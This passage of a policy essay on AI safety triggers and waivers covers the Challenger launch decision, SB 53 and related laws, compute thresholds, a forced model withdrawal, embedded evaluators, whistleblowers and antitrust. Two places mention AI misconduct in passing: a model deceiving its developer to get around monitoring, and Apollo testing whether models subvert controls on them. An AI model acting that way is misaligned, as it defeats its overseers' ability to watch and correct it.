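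That evening, in a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F. Participants later described the ensuing argument in testimony to the Presidential Commission. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He added that NASA might have to wait until April for warmer weather.

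Mulloy had a point, because a limit proposed the night before launch has none of the advantages of one fixed in advance. The engineers also couldn't quantify the danger, and soot had got past an O-ring even on a flight at 75°F. But they had wanted better data for months, and the lack of it was a poor reason to assume that the seal would work.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol now recommended launching. Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready, but Lund later explained the reversal by saying, "We had to prove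 to them that we weren't ready." Because the data were inconclusive, the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof, as it often does in AI testing.

The data were more conclusive than they looked. The managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which had taken place at a wide range of temperatures. They left out the flights without damage, nearly all of which had been warm. The commission counted heat damage to field joints on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage would be about one in 300. NASA had also raised the pressure of a leak test that could itself lead to damage, but the same calculation for the 15 flights after that change still gives a chance of only about one in 90.

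Challenger launched with its joints at about 31°F and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard. The senior officials who approved the launch testified that nobody had told them about Thiokol's objections. Mulloy considered the matter settled at a lower level, and because no launch rule covered joint temperature, he saw nothing to waive. The Presidential Commission was surprised to learn that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference.

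### Mistake or misconduct

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the disaster as a case of organisational misconduct, in which managers under pressure knowingly break rules. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recounts how that theory failed in the thirteenth month of the project, when she checked the three most controversial alleged violations in the commission's report against NASA's own procedures and found that they had followed the rules. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward and concluded that the accident resulted from "mistake, not misconduct".

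Vaughan's explanation is the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers find unexpected damage and treat it as a danger. They then analyse it, find a reason to think the shuttle can tolerate it, and formally accept the risk. After the shuttle returns safely, they compare the next damage with what they accepted before, so the standard loosens without anyone deciding to loosen it. NASA hadn't expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. By 1984 it accepted up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her view that the commission mistook a formal waiver procedure for recklessness.

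The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. A run of successes is weak evidence of safety when disasters are fairly rare. If each flight had a 4 percent chance of ending in disaster, six flights in a row would succeed 78 percent of the time, and 24 in a row 38 percent of the time.

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, rejects the word "mistake" because it makes a series of choices sound like a slip. NASA chose Thiokol although the company's booster design ranked last of four, cut spending on safety testing, and let the crew fly without telling them about the engineers' warnings. Even if no rule required managers to pass those warnings up, Allinson argues, people should do more than the rules require in an emergency. The commission also put more weight on pressure. NASA had flown nine missions in 1985 and planned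 fifteen for 1986, and the commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer".

Vaughan's account fits the years before the launch better. Mulloy imposed the constraint voluntarily, which a manager who cared only about the schedule would be unlikely to do. NASA lost another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after years of accepting damage from foam that broke off during launch. Investigators found much the same drift, although most of the managers had changed.

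Her account fits the final night less well. By then the engineers were no longer treating the risk as normal. Even under Mulloy's loose reading of the constraint, NASA was supposed to stay within its past experience, but this launch would be more than 20 degrees colder than any before it. Managers heard this from the people who knew the seals best and chose to launch anyway. Schedule pressure is a more natural explanation for that choice than habit, though years of accepting damage must have made it easier.

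Vaughan's account is the more worrying of the two for anyone writing a trigger. A company can replace managers who knowingly take risks, but honest managers who follow the procedure can waive a trigger six times and believe each time that they are being careful.

### Who could waive, and at what cost

| | Who could waive | What record it left | What it cost the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifts in the 1980s | Regulators, often by loosening the accounting | Little, since the thrift then appeared to comply | Usually nothing, while strictness brought political trouble |
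| Banks since 1991 | The bank's regulator, with the FDIC's agreement | Written reasons, and an inspector general's report after a large loss | Possible public blame if the bank fails |
| Shuttle, 1985–86 | The manager of the booster project | An entry in an internal tracking system | Nothing until the accident |

Most of the people at AI companies who can set a trigger aside are also responsible for the launch, as Mulloy was. Their decisions are often more visible than his were, at least when the company publishes its test results and its reasons for releasing a model. But information published after a release comes too late to stop it, just as the report on IndyMac came too late.

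A developer could easily copy the rule that a waiver expires after 90 days, but this alone might achieve little. NASA had to renew its waiver before every flight, and each renewal was easier than the last because the previous shuttle had returned safely. The more useful part of the bank rule is that the agency whose fund will pay if the bank fails must also sign the waiver.

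## Law and outside checks: who can hold a developer to its trigger

An AI company can waive its own triggers without outside approval, but governments have gained some power over what happens next. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, the European Union can tell a developer to withdraw a model, and in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models.

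### Laws that enforce the company's own words

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's capability thresholds and how it applies safeguards based on its test results, but the law sets no thresholds and requires no particular response. California can therefore penalise Heron's developer for not waiting for outside testing if the developer promised to wait, but not if it promised only to consider appropriate measures and did consider them.

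Only the state's attorney general can sue. The office apparently brought no public case in the law's first eleven months, despite the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law so closely that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three a de facto national standard. New York will require developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November 2026, while California allows 15 days.

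| Law | In force | When a developer changes its framework | What backs the duty | Training compute that brings a model under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | It publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation | More than 10^26 operations |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much as in California | Up to $1 million for a first violation | More than 10^26 |
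| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, but frameworks and audits from 2028 | Much as in California | A yearly outside audit | More than 10^26 |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | It sends the new version to the EU's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more | More than 10^25 |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories promise to follow their own frameworks and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is the closest any of these four regimes comes to a duty to stop, although each company defines "acceptable" for itself. The European Commission can test a model itself, tell the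 developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a developer that refuses. It doesn't appear to have announced any such fine yet.

A European fine could be large enough to change a company's decision. Suppose a company earned $68 billion in its last financial year, equal to four quarters like Anthropic's third quarter of 2026. The maximum fine, three percent of that, would be about $2 billion. In the earlier illustration, a delay cost the company $1.3 billion but spared it $0.78 billion in expected harm, so the expected loss from exposure had to exceed the remaining $0.5 billion or so. If the company expected the maximum fine, it would delay once the chance of exposure passed about 9 percent, compared with 13 percent under a $1 million fine. The difference is small because exposure would also cost the company $4 billion through damage to its reputation. For a company with no reputation to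 lose, the $1 million fine would never be enough, while the European fine would be enough at a 26 percent chance of exposure.

### Promising less

A law that enforces promises without setting a minimum gives companies a reason to promise less. OpenAI's pledge to halt work on Critical models is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company has designated a different document under California's law. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the three earlier versions are no longer on the portal that hosted them. The changelog is still there, so readers can see what Anthropic says it changed but can't check it against the earlier texts.

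A company can have innocent reasons for keeping its legal filing separate from its voluntary policy. The filing has to follow the statute's terms, and a company that risked a fine for every missed goal would publish fewer goals. The law still partly covers voluntary policies, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has probably not broken this rule.

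The 30-day rule on revisions leaves another gap. Read literally, it would let Heron's developer raise its threshold on Monday, release Heron on Tuesday, and publish the new threshold with its reasons four weeks later. The developer would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time of the release. The reasons it gives for the revision also needn't identify every change, but Zhu's proposed list would close that gap.

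Legislators could remove much of the incentive by setting a minimum threshold, such as the common one that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes. SB 53 already defines the harm it covers, roughly an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. But it leaves each company to decide which abilities make such an incident likely.

Illinois has instead concentrated on checking compliance. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that the auditor must get access to all necessary materials. A draft of California's SB 53 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025) required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

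An auditor could check whether Heron's developer did the outside testing it promised. Most promises now have no such check. But the audit would probably come after the launch, and the auditor couldn't fault the developer for choosing a lax threshold. The developer also picks the auditor. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee auditors, which should make it harder for developers to choose a lenient one.

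### Which warnings reach the state

A regulator can't enforce a trigger if it never hears about the warning. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but most kinds of incident it defines count only once someone has been harmed. Stolen weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. No harm is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A test score that crosses a threshold isn't a critical safety incident, and the Hugging Face break-in arguably wasn't one either.

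Some test results reach California more slowly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The office keeps these summaries confidential. State officials could learn from one that a company was running a very dangerous unreleased model, but they would have no authority under this law to stop it.

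### Counting operations

The three state laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. Compute is easier to measure than danger, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations.

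Counting training compute more carefully wouldn't bring those models back under the law. SB 53 already counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anthropic has clarified that its compute figure includes them too, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

Anthropic probably still qualifies as a frontier developer, because that takes only one frontier model, meaning a model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the thread, points out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 10^26. But the duties to follow a framework and publish risk assessments apply only to a developer's frontier models. A company could train one enormous model, comply with the law for that model, and not have to publish a risk assessment for a smaller model that is nearly as dangerous.

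Better training methods will widen this gap. Nesov guesses that new techniques in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. A model that once took 2 × 10^26 operations to train would then take about 0.7 × 10^26 and fall below the law's threshold, even though it was just as capable. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that more than 200 models will exceed the threshold by 2030. That could still happen if companies keep using more compute for training, but the law would miss capable models trained with less.

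The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it covers more models, and exceeding it creates only a presumption that a model is especially risky. Because the measure is crude, it makes sense that a developer can argue against that presumption and that the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify it. One possible addition is *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Loss captures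 improvements in training methods, which a compute count misses. But it doesn't measure what models learn later through reinforcement learning, including much of their skill at coding and science. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, wants to collaborate but thinks limits based on loss would need to be combined with other measures.

### A forced withdrawal

In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open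 Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The withdrawal shows that a government can compel a response even when nobody's framework has a trigger for it. That is valuable because the people who write thresholds can't foresee every danger. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold when Mythos Preview turned out to be so good at hacking. The officials who ordered the withdrawal also had no launch revenue to protect, and Anthropic couldn't waive or reinterpret the order.

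The case against the order is that nobody could plan for it, and outsiders can't easily judge it. Without a published condition, other developers don't know what to avoid, and the public can't tell whether there was a serious problem or whether 19 days was long enough to fix it. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework. Officials with this much discretion could punish a company that had annoyed them or spare one with friends in government. They could also do nothing, as bank regulators often did in the 1980s.

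Governments probably need some power to act on surprises. They could keep that power and still publish their reasons for using it, with secrets removed, and the conditions for putting a model back on sale. Companies would then have something to prepare for, and a later government would find it harder to ignore the same danger.

### Assessors inside the building

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already promised something similar. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's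 largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

This is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilots fall short of the pledge but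 is glad that OpenAI started them voluntarily.

An assessor who finds something alarming can't simply publish it. OpenAI sees Transluce's report first and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but OpenAI isn't allowed to ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both disclose when such limits affected their conclusions, as METR could in its assessment of Anthropic.

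The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A capability threshold is most useful before release, while a model is still internal. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had crossed a threshold, it could warn OpenAI but not the public.

However, it could go straight to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings and can hear disputes over access and redactions. Since the board can reverse the leadership's decisions, an outsider now has a route to people who could stop a launch, which Thiokol's engineers did not have the night before Challenger flew.

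Small redactions can matter too. METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed a reference to an unpublished draft from an earlier review at OpenAI's request. The reference was in a discussion of whether OpenAI had followed METR's advice to give clear criteria for its Preparedness thresholds. METR kept its conclusions, but readers lost a detail about how OpenAI had written its triggers.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers usually allow this for software flaws, because early publication helps attackers. The delay makes less sense when the finding is a reason not to launch and the launch happens before publication.

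Anthropic's plans sound more generous. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and says the evaluators will report incidents. Neither company has given its assessors a vote on releases.

### Employees who speak up

Employees may see a warning months before any assessor does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person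 who made the report.

These rules cover any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including those below the compute threshold. They also help an employee who thinks the company is following a framework that is too weak, provided the danger is specific. A general fear that AI could cause human extinction, like the one Coxon expressed on leaving Anthropic, might not qualify. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the authority to act, but it doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators.

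That omission mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR was the job and that the company objected to how it was done. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

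Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. A company may reasonably control who receives its confidential information, but a safety researcher may also reasonably think that an evaluator needs some of it. Either way, other employees now have reason to be careful. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

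OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, announced five weeks later, at least makes the rules clearer. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything of substance. This protects staff from breaking a rule by accident, but an employee with a complaint about OpenAI may not want it involved.

### Pausing together

If a company breaks its promise mainly because rivals won't wait, the obvious remedy is for them all to agree to wait, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to hold back products can easily count as one. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction. The Court answered that the law "precludes inquiry into the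 question whether competition is good or bad".

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Supporting a slowdown isn't the same as agreeing to one, so the subscribers will probably need better evidence than speeches. But even a weak case can make lawyers nervous about future meetings.

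Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right about work on a company's own models. Anthropic did not need permission to delay training by six weeks, nor did OpenAI need it to cancel GPT-6.1. Amodei's request matters for the harder problem of deciding together who pauses, for how long, and how to detect cheating.

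Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss a slowdown could also use the meetings to protect their prices or keep out newcomers. But guidance only covers what the government is unlikely to challenge, and it wouldn't stop customers from suing, as the subscribers did in September.

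Pachocki's proposal partly avoids the problem, since each company would adopt the limits individually. A court might still infer an agreement if the companies had worked out the limits together in private. Lobbying for a law is much less legally risky, because the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly petition the government even for rules that restrict competition. The companies could ask Congress to require every developer whose model meets a stated trigger to pause, so none would have to rely on a rival's promise.
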